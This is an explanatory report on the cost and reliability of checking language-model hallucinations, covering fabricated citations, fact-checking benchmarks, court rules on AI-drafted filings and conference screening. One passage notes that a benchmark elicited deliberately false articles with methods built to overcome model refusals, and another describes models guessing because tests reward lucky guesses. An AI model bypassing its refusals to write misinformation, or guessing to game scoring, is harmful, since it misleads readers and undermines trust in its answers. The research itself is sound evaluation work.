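A language model can write a false article in seconds. Refuting it may require a fact-checker to search for evidence, compare several sources, establish what was true at the time and consult a specialist. Nobody can do this for every article, so fact-checkers and news organisations screen texts quickly and choose a few for a full check. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that false text from language models can overload this process.

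They rate false articles on five qualities that a fact-checker might notice during screening:

- how many specific, testable claims the article contains
- how much harm it could do if people believed it
- how authoritative its sources look
- how closely it resembles real journalism
- how much work it would take to check

An article that rates highly on the first four looks worth checking, and one that rates highly on the last takes a long time to check. A model can produce articles that fit both descriptions. For example, it can attribute to a real government agency a claim that nobody could check without an expert or unpublished data. Such an article goes to the front of the queue and delays the checking of everything behind it.

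Automation doesn't remove the imbalance. Huang and colleagues found that checking a false article with AI agents was 3 to 169 times as expensive as writing it. If that is right, a company that fully checks everything its model writes would spend far more on checking than on writing.

However, this evidence comes from deliberate misinformation. Huang and colleagues used seven methods to ask seven models for false or misleading articles, and some of the methods were designed to overcome a model's refusal. Ordinary hallucinations are not deliberate, and many are easy to check against a document the reader already has. The argument applies better to some accidental errors, such as fabricated court cases, which look precise and official and take much longer to look up than to write.

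*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) studies false references in scientific papers. It cites an audit of the 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, ran the audit and found fabricated citations in 53 papers, all of which had passed peer review. Another conference, ICLR, ran an automated reference checker in 2026 and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations, but it also reported a significant rate of false alarms.

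A false alarm might lead a conference to reject an honest author's paper, so Kim and colleagues argue that a person must review every flag. That workload depends on the false-positive rate, which varied more than tenfold among the tools Kim's team tested. People also have to decide what counts as an error. If a reference names a real paper but the wrong conference, some checkers treat it as a hallucination and others don't. Conferences haven't agreed on a definition, and the choice affects which checker performs best.

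If people must review every claim a checker flags, the checker reduces their work by a fixed proportion, but the work still grows with the amount of text. The checker in the earlier example flagged about 120 of every 1,000 claims, leaving reviewers roughly an eighth as much to read. An eightfold increase in text would return their workload to its original level, and OpenRouter's non-agentic traffic grew more than eightfold in a year.

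Kim and colleagues accept automation but object to acting on a program's verdict without a person's review. They built one of the tools in their comparison, bibtex-updater, and got their best results from a cascade in which it settles the clear cases and a language model handles the rest. They warn that these results may overstate how well their tool works, because they developed it alongside the test.

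### A named person must verify

Courts have mostly treated hallucination as a question of responsibility. On 20 November 2026, the Tenth Circuit adopted the rule it had proposed on 18 September. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to appeals from six states, including Wyoming, where a lower court had sanctioned the attorneys in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*.

Lawyers may still use AI to prepare a document, but they must certify that a person has checked it before they file it. The same applies to people who represent themselves. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, in *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), lists three things that the person must verify:

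- Every legal source in the document exists.
- The quotations and citations are accurate.
- The decisions support the arguments for which the document cites them.

A program can do much of the checking for the first two by searching a legal database. The third usually requires someone to read the decision and understand the argument. The filing must also comply with procedural and ethical rules, base its factual statements on the case record, and have no improper purpose, such as delay.

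A client can lose the case because of the penalties. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the court can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. It can also impose a fine or make the filer pay some of the other side's legal fees. According to РАПСИ, the court can act against the lawyer who signed the document, the client, or both. A lawyer may also face discipline, from a reprimand to losing the right to practise before the court.

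The court had already used some of these powers. In December 2025 the Tenth Circuit ruled against Rashonna Moore, who was representing herself in an employment discrimination case. The judges upheld the lower court's decision because she had missed a filing deadline and, as an alternative ground, dismissed her appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI in her filings.

Critics can reasonably ask what the Tenth Circuit's new rule adds. It mainly adds the certificate, which makes it harder for a lawyer to claim ignorance, and two explicit penalties, waiving an issue and striking a document. Chris Wolpert, the court's clerk, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings but that the court kept seeing AI-generated material that nobody had checked properly, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report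 on the proposal. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough. The Tenth Circuit received only a few comments on its draft and became the first of the 13 federal appeals courts to adopt such a rule.

The best argument for this approach is that a court can punish a person but not a program. A lawyer who could lose a case, or a licence, has a strong reason to read the citations. The duty also spreads the work, because each filing comes with someone who must answer for it. The number of checkers therefore grows with the number of people filing, which could not happen with a central team of reviewers.

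Making people check their own citations works less well if each person files more. A lawyer who uses AI to write three times as many briefs has three times as many citations to verify. A certificate also can't prove that the lawyer checked them, and a lawyer who would file a brief without reading it might sign the certificate just as carelessly. People without lawyers may check honestly and still not recognise that a real decision doesn't support their argument.

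Supporters of human verification also disagree about who should do it. Lawyers have long been able to delegate work while remaining responsible for it. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, has a code of conduct that makes solicitors accountable for the work of people they supervise, and it added a passage on AI to its supervision guidance in June 2026. If the same principle applies to AI, a solicitor must answer for a fabricated case in a draft, much as for a trainee's mistake, but may still ask a trainee to look up the citations. The title of Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) expresses a stricter position, that the lawyer cannot leave this check to other staff.

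Henderson, citing Damien Charlotin, who keeps the public database of court cases with hallucinated citations, reports that the number of such cases fell worldwide in 2026. Charlotin attributes the fall partly to better models and partly to greater awareness of hallucination, which fits the courts' belief that people can learn to check. The Tenth Circuit's rule can't be the reason, since it isn't yet in force.

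### Repair the model

Adam Kalai, two of his colleagues at OpenAI and a fourth researcher argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models hallucinate because of how developers train and test them. For example, they asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They think models guess because the usual tests reward a lucky guess more than an admission of ignorance, and they propose changing the scoring. In their view, hallucination is not inevitable, since a model can always decline to answer.

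On this view, a filter leaves the cause of hallucination in place. It may stop one invented birthday from reaching a reader, but the model will keep inventing others, and each check costs money. A change to the model may be expensive to develop, but it then affects every answer at little or no extra cost. The model could then make fewer errors even while producing more text, which outside checking cannot achieve.

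OpenAI also has a commercial interest, because it sells models and would benefit if customers believed that better ones could solve the problem. The evidence so far is mixed. Charlotin credits improved models with part of the fall in court cases, but the newest models on Vectara's leaderboard did not consistently summarise articles more faithfully than older ones. These findings may be compatible, because Vectara's test gives the model the article. Learning to abstain when unsure might therefore barely change a model's score there, even if it helped a great deal with questions like the one about Kalai's birthday.

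Even if repair leaves a model making few errors, its user can't tell which answers contain them. A judge would presumably still want a lawyer to look up every case in a brief, however rarely the model invented one.

### Where the views fit together

These views overlap more than a title like *Manual fact-checking is over* suggests. Caulfield writes that his agent's output "requires human validation" and expects fact-checking to keep thriving as a profession. Hobbs and Hinson store the evidence behind each verdict so a reviewer can inspect it. They used AI assistants to help draft their paper and take full responsibility for its contents, much as a lawyer would under the Tenth Circuit's rule. OpenAI, whose researchers want to repair the model, has also published advice on building guardrails.

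A law firm could therefore combine all four approaches. It could choose a model that often outputs "I don't know" instead of guessing, run a program that looks up every citation in a draft, and then have a lawyer read the cited decisions and sign the certificate. The program would flag a nonexistent case in seconds, leaving the lawyer more time to consider whether the real cases support the argument.

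The approaches conflict over which checks the lawyer may skip. A checker saves the most labour when people read only the claims it flags, but the Tenth Circuit requires a person to verify every authority, including those that a program has passed. Verifying 30 citations in a brief at five minutes each takes two and a half hours, which is reasonable when someone's case depends on it. Nobody could apply the same standard to a chatbot with a billion users. Nobody signs most of its answers, and only the person who asked the question is likely to check them.

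Better models would also make checkers less efficient, since precision falls with the base rate of errors. If developers cut that rate from 1.3 percent to 0.13 percent, the same checker would raise more than 100 false alarms for every error it caught. Hobbs and Hinson warn that false alarms waste an expert's time and lead people to ignore the checker, so reviewers might well miss a real error when it is flagged.

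Readers would still be better off with the improved model. Without any checker, it would give them about one hallucination per 1,000 claims. The original model would give them about four, even if reviewers removed every hallucination the checker flagged. A company that made this improvement might reasonably stop checking casual conversations and keep its reviewers for medical or legal answers, where one error can do serious harm.

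How much a company should rely on each defence depends on five factual questions:

- How much does it cost to check a claim, compared with producing it? Programs can check everything only if somebody is willing to pay for it.
- How many sound claims do checkers flag by mistake, and how much human work does that create?
- What share of hallucinations do the defences remove, including the plausible errors that readers are least likely to notice?
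- How reliably do human reviewers catch the errors in front of them, especially when they are tired or trust the program that helped them?
- How far can developers reduce hallucination by changing the model, and how many useful answers would users lose if it declined to guess?

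## What a check costs compared with what it checks

A company may not be able to afford to check everything its model writes. The cost depends mainly on where the evidence comes from. Comparing a claim with a document already at hand can cost much less than writing the claim, while searching the web for evidence can cost many times more.

### The parts of the price

Suppose a model reads a 1,000-token document and writes a 300-token answer containing ten claims. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the list price of GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the answer costs 0.5 cents.

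The table compares this cost with the cost of each step of a check. The judging prices come from *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, which tested the decision model Jev and the larger GPT-6 Astra on claims with documents of roughly this length. The price of 2.5 cents per search is the one Huang and colleagues used in *VEX-Bench*.

| Step | Cost (cents) | Multiple of the cost of writing |
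|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer with GPT-6 Sol | 0.5 | 1 |
| Splitting it into claims with the same model | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Judging ten claims with Jev | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Judging ten claims with GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 18 |
| One web search for each claim | 25 | 50 |

Splitting a text into separate claims costs nearly as much as writing the text, because the model that splits it has to write the claims out again. A company can use a smaller model for this step.

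Most of the cost of judging a claim comes from input tokens. GPT-6 Astra used an average of 843 input tokens and ten output tokens per claim. If its output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, as GPT-6 Sol's do, input made up about 94 percent of the bill. A judge that takes claims one at a time also has to process the source again for each one, so ten claims about a 1,000-token document require 10,000 tokens of input. Jev used more input tokens per claim than Astra but cost 1/187 as much, because its maker charges so little for each one. Very little of the difference comes from the fact that a decision model writes no prose.

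Judging the whole answer at once would avoid the rereading but make a single wrong detail easier to miss. In one set of news summaries, Hobbs and Hinson examined 15 claims that GauntletScore judged correctly and its Reader A, working alone, did not. Eight of those correct judgments depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time.

### Searching for evidence

Huang and colleagues provide the best measurements of what searching costs. An article by Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.38 cents to generate. Checking it with a web-searching agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 17.89 cents, with 11.50 cents spent on searches and 6.39 cents on the model's reading and writing. Each search cost 2.5 cents, so the agent ran between four and five per article. Across all seven models in the test, searching accounted for about two thirds of the cost of checking.

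The average article cost about 12 times as much to check as to write, but the ratio ran from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Nearly all of that variation comes from the cost of writing, which ranged from 0.13 to 4.34 cents. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written the article. Grok's ratio is so high because its articles are very cheap to write, not because they are much harder to check.

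These articles were deliberately false, so the result only partly applies to ordinary hallucination. Most claims in an ordinary answer are true, and one search will often confirm them, whereas an agent may search repeatedly for an event that never happened. But each article is about one subject, and an answer that covers ten unrelated subjects could need more searches. The costs are also partly estimates, because the team inferred the checker's token use from the length of its transcripts.

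Open-domain checking takes a lot of work because nobody knows in advance how much searching a claim will need. The checker has to choose search terms, read several pages and perhaps search again using a name or date it has found. If it finds nothing, the claim may be false, or the evidence may be somewhere it hasn't looked. More searches don't guarantee a verdict, since some claims depend on unpublished data.

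A checking model can avoid the searches by relying on what it learned in training. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,621 answers, some of which contradicted well-established facts, without giving the judges any evidence. Perplexity's Decider checked all of them for 1.6 cents with a balanced accuracy of 78.9 percent, while GPT-6 Sol reached 81.6 percent for $3.33. However, a model can't detect an error about something it never learned, such as last week's news or a small company's accounts.

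### Lookups and supplied documents

Looking something up in a database is much cheaper than searching the web, because the checker is looking for a specific record and can stop when it finds it. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) describes RefChecker, a program that looks for each of a scientific paper's references in several bibliographic databases and searches the web only for those it can't resolve there. In a scan of one entire conference, this cost about 4 cents per paper. At that rate, scanning all 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 would cost less than $200. Four cents would buy fewer than two web searches at the *VEX-Bench* price, so RefChecker must have resolved the great majority of references from the databases alone.

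RefChecker is cheap, but it tests only whether the cited work exists and has roughly the right authors, not whether that work supports the sentence that cites it.

Grounded checking takes little compute for a similar reason. The source has a fixed length, and the checker doesn't need to search beyond it. Oukelmoun and colleagues' checker, HallDetect, calls a language model once, to split the answer. Only its small entailment model processes the source. That model needs less than a gigabyte of memory and can run alongside the splitter on a consumer graphics card. By comparison, the version of SelfCheckGPT they tested had to generate five extra answers.

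Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models scored claims at least as well as language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But they assumed somebody had already found the right reference text. This reduction therefore applies much more to a company whose chatbot answers from its own manuals than to one whose chatbot answers questions about anything.

A panel of small models is another cheap option. Onofri and Di Pietro (2026) combined ten freely available models, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters, in a system called RAIM, which uses a statistical formula with learned weights for each model's verdict. According to Hobbs and Hinson, RAIM scored about 2.9 points of balanced accuracy below a leading commercial model on eight tests, at about one sixty-fourth of the price. That is a good bargain for most uses, though the difference in accuracy could matter a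 great deal in a hospital.

A cheap checker can match an expensive one on balanced accuracy and still be a poor substitute. On 2,675 answers with a supplied source, Liu and colleagues found that Decider and GPT-6 Sol both scored 82.7 percent, at a cost of $0.09 and $10.97 respectively. Decider missed 31.5 percent of the answers containing hallucinations, while GPT-6 Sol missed only 5.9 percent. Their scores were equal because Decider wrongly flagged only 3.2 percent of sound answers, compared with 28.8 percent for GPT-6 Sol. Cheap models may also perform worse on long documents. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared 14 decision models as general-purpose judges and found that even the strongest scored 10 to 12 points below GPT-5.6 on long inputs.

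### Cascades

A cascade pays for an expensive check only when a cheap one leaves a claim in doubt. If *c* is the price of the cheap check, *d* the price of the expensive one and *e* the share of claims that go on to the second stage, the average cost per claim is

*C* = *c* + *e* × *d*.

In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef calculated the cost of such a cascade from the stored verdicts of Jev and GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. Jev cost $0.048 per 1,000 claims and Astra $8.93. On average, 29.9 percent of claims went on to Astra, so the formula gives

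0.048 + 0.299 × 8.93 = $2.72 per 1,000 claims.

The actual figure was $2.92, because the claims with uncertain results from Jev cost about 8 percent more than average to check with Astra. Those claims presumably came with longer documents. The cascade still cost about a third as much as using Astra for everything, with almost the same balanced accuracy.

Jev's fee is less than 2 percent of the total, so making Jev cheaper would save almost nothing. The bill depends on how many claims go on to Astra and hardly at all on which ones. When Do Rosario and Atef sent a random 30.9 percent of the claims to Astra, the cost was $2.81 and the balanced accuracy was still within half a point of Astra's. Choosing claims by Jev's confidence did better than choosing at random at all six budgets they tried, by 0.7 to 2.5 points, but 495 claims are too few to rule out luck.

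The cheaper checks also miss more errors. Jev alone missed 23.2 percent of the unsupported claims, the cascade 19.2 percent and Astra 14.1 percent. At the earlier base rate of 13 hallucinations per 1,000 claims, Jev would catch ten of them for a total of 5 cents. Astra would catch about one more and cost nearly $9. The extra expense is easily justified to catch a wrong dose in a patient leaflet, but not a mistake about a film's release date.

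CustomGPT.ai, whose product includes claim verification, employs do Rosario and Atef, but they report these weaknesses plainly. They also show that their data isn't enough to determine the best share of claims to escalate. When they repeatedly chose Jev's confidence cut-off using part of the data, they usually got one of two settings, which sent 17 or 65 percent of all claims to Astra. The first would cost $1.62 per 1,000 claims and the second $6.43. A company would need many more labelled examples before it could set a budget.

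GauntletScore escalates far more claims. Its two fast readers settled 5,911 of the 29,320 claims in the published test, or 20 percent, and were right about 98.7 percent of those. They settle only claims that both find supported, so their 74 mistakes were all unsupported claims that got through, about 1 percent of the unsupported claims in the test. The fast route is therefore very safe, but the slow, expensive third reader still had to check four claims in five. The design can save at most a fifth of that reader's cost, and it adds the cost of the other two. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the difference in accuracy between the full system and the third reader alone was not statistically significant. A customer who wants only a verdict would probably do better to pay for the third reader alone. The reasons to choose the full system are that it keeps a record of evidence and rejects fewer sound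 claims. Hobbs and Hinson say they tuned this version for accuracy and plan to let the fast readers settle more claims.

The share of cases escalated depends heavily on the task. In Kim and colleagues' test on scientific references, database lookups decided 86 percent of entries, which would leave only about 14 percent for a language model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which had models choose the better of two answers, found that a cascade could match GPT-6 on both an easier and a harder workload. It escalated 31 percent of cases on the easier one, at 41 percent of GPT-6's cost, but 74 percent on the harder one, where it saved only a quarter of the cost.

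Liu and colleagues built cascades entirely from decision models, without an expensive model at the end. The most accurate one runs first, and the others recheck its least certain verdicts. These cascades matched or beat GPT-6 Sol at detecting factual errors, fabrications and departures from a source, at 1 to 3 percent of its cost. They were worse at finding contradictions within an answer and violations of the user's instructions.

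Stopping early can also keep the cost of a repeated check low. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes an educational company's system that runs the same judge up to five times and flags a text only if every run fails it. The system stops as soon as one run passes the text. Most texts pass on the first run, so the average cost is close to that of a single check. The drawback is that a hallucination goes unflagged if even one run misses it.

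### Reusing verdicts and checking only some claims

Storing a checker's verdicts avoids paying to search for the same claim twice. If thousands of users ask for the capital of Australia, the checker can search once and apply the verdict to every later answer. If 40 percent of claims were repeats, this would save about 40 percent of the search bill. The saving is largest for a service that gets the same questions every day, such as an airline's help desk, and close to zero for one that summarises private documents.

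A stored verdict can go out of date, or the system can apply it to the wrong claim. "The mayor is Lena Ortiz" may be true until the next election, so the system needs a rule for when to check again. It must also recognise the same claim in different words without confusing it with a similar one. A verdict on a drug's dose for adults would be dangerous if the system applied it to children.

A company can also reuse a reference answer across checks. *To Jev or Not to Jev* tested decision models that compared answers with a reference, which a stronger model wrote once for each question. With the reference, the best decision model came close to a reasoning model's accuracy at about one sixteenth of the cost. This works best when many answers to the same question need judging, because they share the cost of the reference.

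For everything else, the company has to decide which claims are worth paying to check. At the list prices above, using Jev to judge all of the estimated 15 billion claims a day that pass through Google's interfaces would cost about $720,000 a day, provided that a source document was available for each. GPT-6 Astra would cost $134 million a day, and a single web search per claim would cost $375 million. Google would pay less than list price, particularly for searches, but the differences are so large that the order would probably stay the same. A large company could afford grounded checking of every claim, but not a web search for each one.

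A simple calculation can guide the choice. If a check costs *k*, the base rate is *b* and the detection rate is *r*, the cost of catching one hallucination is

*k* / (*b* × *r*).

At 2.5 cents per search, with 1.3 percent of claims hallucinated and 70 percent of those detected, catching one hallucination costs about $2.75. A search is worth its price for any claim where an error would do more than $2.75 of harm, which includes most medical, legal and financial advice. If the model improved and the rate of hallucinated claims fell to 0.13 percent, catching one hallucination would cost $27.50, and the company could reasonably check fewer claims.

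Choosing which claims to check also has to be cheap. A fixed rule that picks out numbers, quotations and citations costs almost nothing, but it will miss a sentence such as "this medicine is safe during pregnancy". A language model can flag that sentence as risky, but the company then has to pay to run the model on every claim, so it saves money only on the later, more expensive steps.

### Delay

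In a live chat, time can be a tighter limit than money. Chatbots usually show an answer word by word as the model produces it. To check the answer first, the company must either hold all of it back, which makes the user wait, or check and release it one sentence at a time. It could also show the text immediately and correct it later, but by then the user may have read it and left.

Decision models are fast enough for the first two options. Liu and colleagues measured averages of 0.22 to 0.62 seconds per call, compared with 1.6 to 2.6 seconds for GPT-6 Sol. A system can judge ten claims at the same time, which takes about as long as judging the slowest one. But it must first split the answer into claims and then find the evidence, and each of those steps adds to the total time.

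Language models that reason at length are slower. In tests by Kim and colleagues, most models typically took 1 to 10 seconds to judge a single reference without looking anything up, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, took about 19 seconds. Full research takes even longer: Mike Caulfield's agent took a whole night to research 82 photographs, or several minutes each. That would be fine for a magazine's fact-checking desk or a lawyer filing a brief next week, but few people would wait that long for a chatbot to answer.

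Cascades reduce the typical delay more than the longest one. On 510 live cases in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the cascade's median time was 0.27 seconds, while GPT-6 alone took 2.10 seconds. The median was low because most cases never reached GPT-6. Those that did had to wait for both models, or about 2.4 seconds at these speeds, so users with the hardest questions wait longest. On the study's harder workload, 74 percent of cases went on to GPT-6, so most users would have had the longer wait.

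### Whether falling prices close the gap

Cheaper models lower the cost of both writing and checking. The table starts from the average costs in *VEX-Bench* and shows what would happen if some prices fell to a tenth.

| | Writing an article (cents) | Checking it (cents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured averages | 1.45 | 17.9 | 12 |
| All model prices fall tenfold, search prices stay the same | 0.145 | 12.1 | 83 |
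| Only the checking model's price falls tenfold | 1.45 | 12.1 | 8 |
| Model and search prices all fall tenfold | 0.145 | 1.8 | 12 |

If models get cheaper and searches don't, a check costs a third less than before, but the ratio of checking cost to writing cost rises from 12 to 83. If only the checking model became free and the cost of writing stayed the same, the ratio would still be about 8, because the searches alone cost 11.5 cents. The gap closes only if the price of searching falls faster than the price of writing, or if checkers need fewer searches to settle a claim.

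A grounded check already costs less than writing the answer with a model as expensive as GPT-6 Sol. Liu and colleagues list prices of 2 to 24 cents per million input tokens for the decision models they tested, compared with $2 for GPT-6 Sol. This advantage should last even if all model prices fall together, because a grounded check needs no searches.

A company's total bill also depends on how much text it has to check. If the price of a check fell tenfold in a year while the amount of text grew twelvefold, as OpenRouter's non-agentic traffic did, spending would still rise by a fifth. These prices also exclude people's time. At $30 an hour, a five-minute review costs $2.50, so reviewing the roughly 120 flags the earlier example checker raised per 1,000 claims would cost about $300, more than 30 times the cost of using GPT-6 Astra to judge them all.

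## False alarms and the human work they create

People who review a checker's warnings may spend much of their time on claims that were correct. The best evidence comes from scientific references, because a reader can usually find out whether a cited paper exists, and several conferences screened their papers for fake references in 2026. A false alarm in that screening amounts to accusing a named author of fabrication.

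### Why most flags are false when errors are rare

Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on three numbers: the base rate *b*, the detection rate *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. The chance that a random claim is a hallucination and gets a flag is *b* × *r*. The chance that it is sound and gets a flag is (1 − *b*) × *f*. Every flag falls on one kind of claim or the other, so

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

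This applies Bayes' rule. For the example checker (*r* = 0.70, *f* = 0.11) and a base rate of 1.3 percent, it gives 0.0091 / (0.0091 + 0.1086), or about 8 percent, which matches the earlier result of one correct flag in 13.

Precision is so low because there are 76 sound claims for every hallucination, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the hallucinations. If the checker caught every hallucination, its precision would rise only to 11 percent. Halving its false-positive rate instead would raise precision to 14 percent. For half of its flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 11 percent to 0.9 percent.

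The same formula can be written with odds:

odds that a flag is right = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *r*/*f*.

The text determines *b*/(1 − *b*), and the checker determines *r*/*f*. A checker with a higher *r*/*f* than another will have higher precision on any text, as long as each checker's *r* and *f* stay the same. But both checkers may still be nearly useless where errors are rare.

### HALLMARK

Kim and colleagues built the HALLMARK benchmark to measure these rates for programs that check references. Its 2,526 bibliography entries include 1,036 real ones, mostly for machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023, and 1,490 that each contain one of 14 types of error. The team made most of the faulty entries by altering real ones or having a language model invent them, and took 108 from real incidents.

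Some citation errors are much easier to find than others. Spotting a publication date in the future takes no search, while finding the wrong authors on a correct title requires checking the paper's record. Most language models caught nearly all the easy errors and did worst on swapped authors and on titles that were one or two words off, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need".

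The main comparison tested thirteen independent tools on 1,119 of the entries. One only looks up each entry's DOI, the permanent identifier publishers assign to a paper. The other twelve are language models that judge an entry from memory. Their false-positive rates ran from 0.043 to 0.702. The table shows six of the thirteen, with the precision each would have if 2 percent of references were fake, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

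| Tool | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 0.218 | 0.043 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision of the thirteen, but it misses more than half of the fakes. The DOI lookup raises slightly fewer false alarms than Gemini but has lower precision because it catches so few fakes. DeepSeek-V3.2 catches about as many fakes as Sonnet 4.6, but it also flags 70 percent of real papers, so its flags are almost useless for telling whether a paper exists.

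A developer who looked only at the benchmark would get a very different impression, because 54 percent of the entries in this comparison are fake. At that base rate, about 87 percent of Sonnet 4.6's flags are right.

The false-positive rates are also less stable than they appear in the table. Changing the wording of the instructions moved a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the order of the models stayed much the same. Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7.2 percent in May 2026 to 15.4 percent in September, with the same instructions and entries. Kim and colleagues attribute this to changes in the online service behind the model's name. A conference that tested the model in May and used it in September could have faced twice as many false alarms as it planned for.

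All twelve models are older than GPT-6, and newer ones may do better. Smaller models did much worse. Four small open models would be cheap to run, but they flagged more than 95 percent of all entries, so people would have to check nearly everything.

### Three ways the checkers fail

When Kim and colleagues let models search bibliographic databases, the models caught more fakes but also flagged more real papers as fake. With up to five searches per entry, GPT-5.1's detection rate rose from 84 to 97 percent and its false-positive rate from 41 to 48 percent. Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate more than tripled, to 43 percent.

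The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, but every database has gaps. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, looked up 904 references in Semantic Scholar, a large index of research, and found no title match for 239 of them. The auditors then searched repeatedly by hand before they called any reference fabricated.

To isolate the effect, Kim and colleagues removed the language model and applied three fixed rules to the same search results from three databases.

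| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 0.835 | 0.729 |
| Flag if fewer than half have a match | 0.417 | 0.201 |
| Flag only if none has a match | 0.251 | 0.049 |

A simple calculation gives similar false-positive rates. If each of three databases lacks a random third of all real papers, then 1 − (2/3)³, or 70 percent, of real papers are missing from at least one database, but only (1/3)³, or 4 percent, are missing from all three.

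The strictest rule misses three quarters of the errors because many of them involve real papers. If a reference gives the right title and the wrong authors, every database will find the title. A better rule also flags references that contradict the database record. The checker must distinguish a search that finds no record from one that fails. During the tests, Semantic Scholar rejected the team's access key, and a program that didn't make this distinction would have counted each rejected search as evidence of fabrication.

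The problem is smaller where databases have good coverage. In a test on 341 references written by ChatGPT, about half of them to real articles, GPT-5.1 with a lookup tool wrongly flagged only 4.5 percent of the real ones, versus 47 percent in the main comparison.

Another of the three failures is low precision at realistic base rates, which follows from the formula. Opus 4.7's precision would be 72 percent if 30 percent of references were fake, 24 percent if 5 percent were, and 3 percent if 0.5 percent were. It could work well for checking papers that somebody already suspects, but poorly for screening every paper a conference receives.

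The remaining failure is with recent papers, because a model that relies on memory can't recognise a paper published after its training data ends. Most of the tested models treated unfamiliar papers as fake. Kim and colleagues tested this with 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and 148 fakes. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41 percent on the older papers to 76 percent on the recent ones. Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged about 60 percent or more of the recent real papers. Only Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 stayed near their earlier rates, at 7 and 12 percent in the May tests. They may have seen more of these papers in training, which would not help them with papers published later.

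This is a serious weakness for a conference, since new submissions cite a lot of new work. A more recent model helps only partly. GPT-5.4, whose training data runs to August 2025, still wrongly flagged 28 percent of the papers from 2024 and 57 percent of those from 2025. Databases also take weeks or months to add new papers, so a search may not show whether a recent paper exists either.

Kim and colleagues tried reminding the models that their knowledge has an end date and telling them to answer "uncertain" when in doubt. GPT-5.1 then wrongly flagged none of the recent references it still judged, but it declined to judge 94 percent of recent references and 53 percent of old ones. The instructions worked better on Sonnet 4.6, which declined to judge 49 percent of recent references and 9 percent of old ones. Its false-positive rate on the recent references it did judge fell from 19 to 10 percent.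 A person would still have to look up the roughly half of recent references that it declined to judge.

### A cascade with fewer false alarms

The cascade mentioned earlier, which runs the team's own program, bibtex-updater, first, gave the best results. The program flags a reference if the databases agree that no such paper exists, or if a record contradicts the details. It settled 882 of the 1,119 entries and passed the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which could search for more evidence. Sonnet classified 151 of those as fake and two as real, and left 84 undecided, which the cascade also flagged.

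Its detection rate was 0.990 and its false-positive rate 0.037. At a 2 percent base rate, about 35 percent of its flags would be right, more than twice the share for any of the independent tools.

Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat these figures as an upper bound and leave the tool out of their ranking. On a separate set of 831 entries, the cascade's false-positive rate rose to 0.058, which would reduce precision to about 26 percent.

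The choice of real entries may also understate how often the cascade raises false alarms. The benchmark included a real paper only if its title appeared in at least two databases. Actual bibliographies include old books, company reports and web pages that no academic database lists. A program that flags whatever it can't confirm would probably raise more false alarms on those.

### How two conferences screened their papers

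ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* describes a program that extracted the references from a submission and looked for them in several databases and on the web. The program's false alarms included real papers whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated into English.

Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewers of a group of papers, examined the flags first. The program chairs, who run the whole selection, then checked every flagged reference. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference, without further review, but let authors appeal.

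This followed a principle ICLR had announced while reviews were still under way. It would use programs that detect AI-written text to decide which papers to examine, but would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence of a violation.

The 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a major venue for language technology, ran its automated check much later, on the final versions of accepted papers. Reviewers had already noticed many non-existent references during the review period, and those papers were no longer under consideration. The check still found more than 100 accepted papers that cited work that did not exist. Here too, software produced the flags and senior members of the program committee confirmed each one. The program chairs rejected the papers, and according to a later note, their authors must resubmit through the normal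 process.

Checking only accepted papers would have cut the number to screen at ICLR by 73 percent, to 5,355. But by then reviewers have spent hours on papers that the conference will reject, and ACL acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans.

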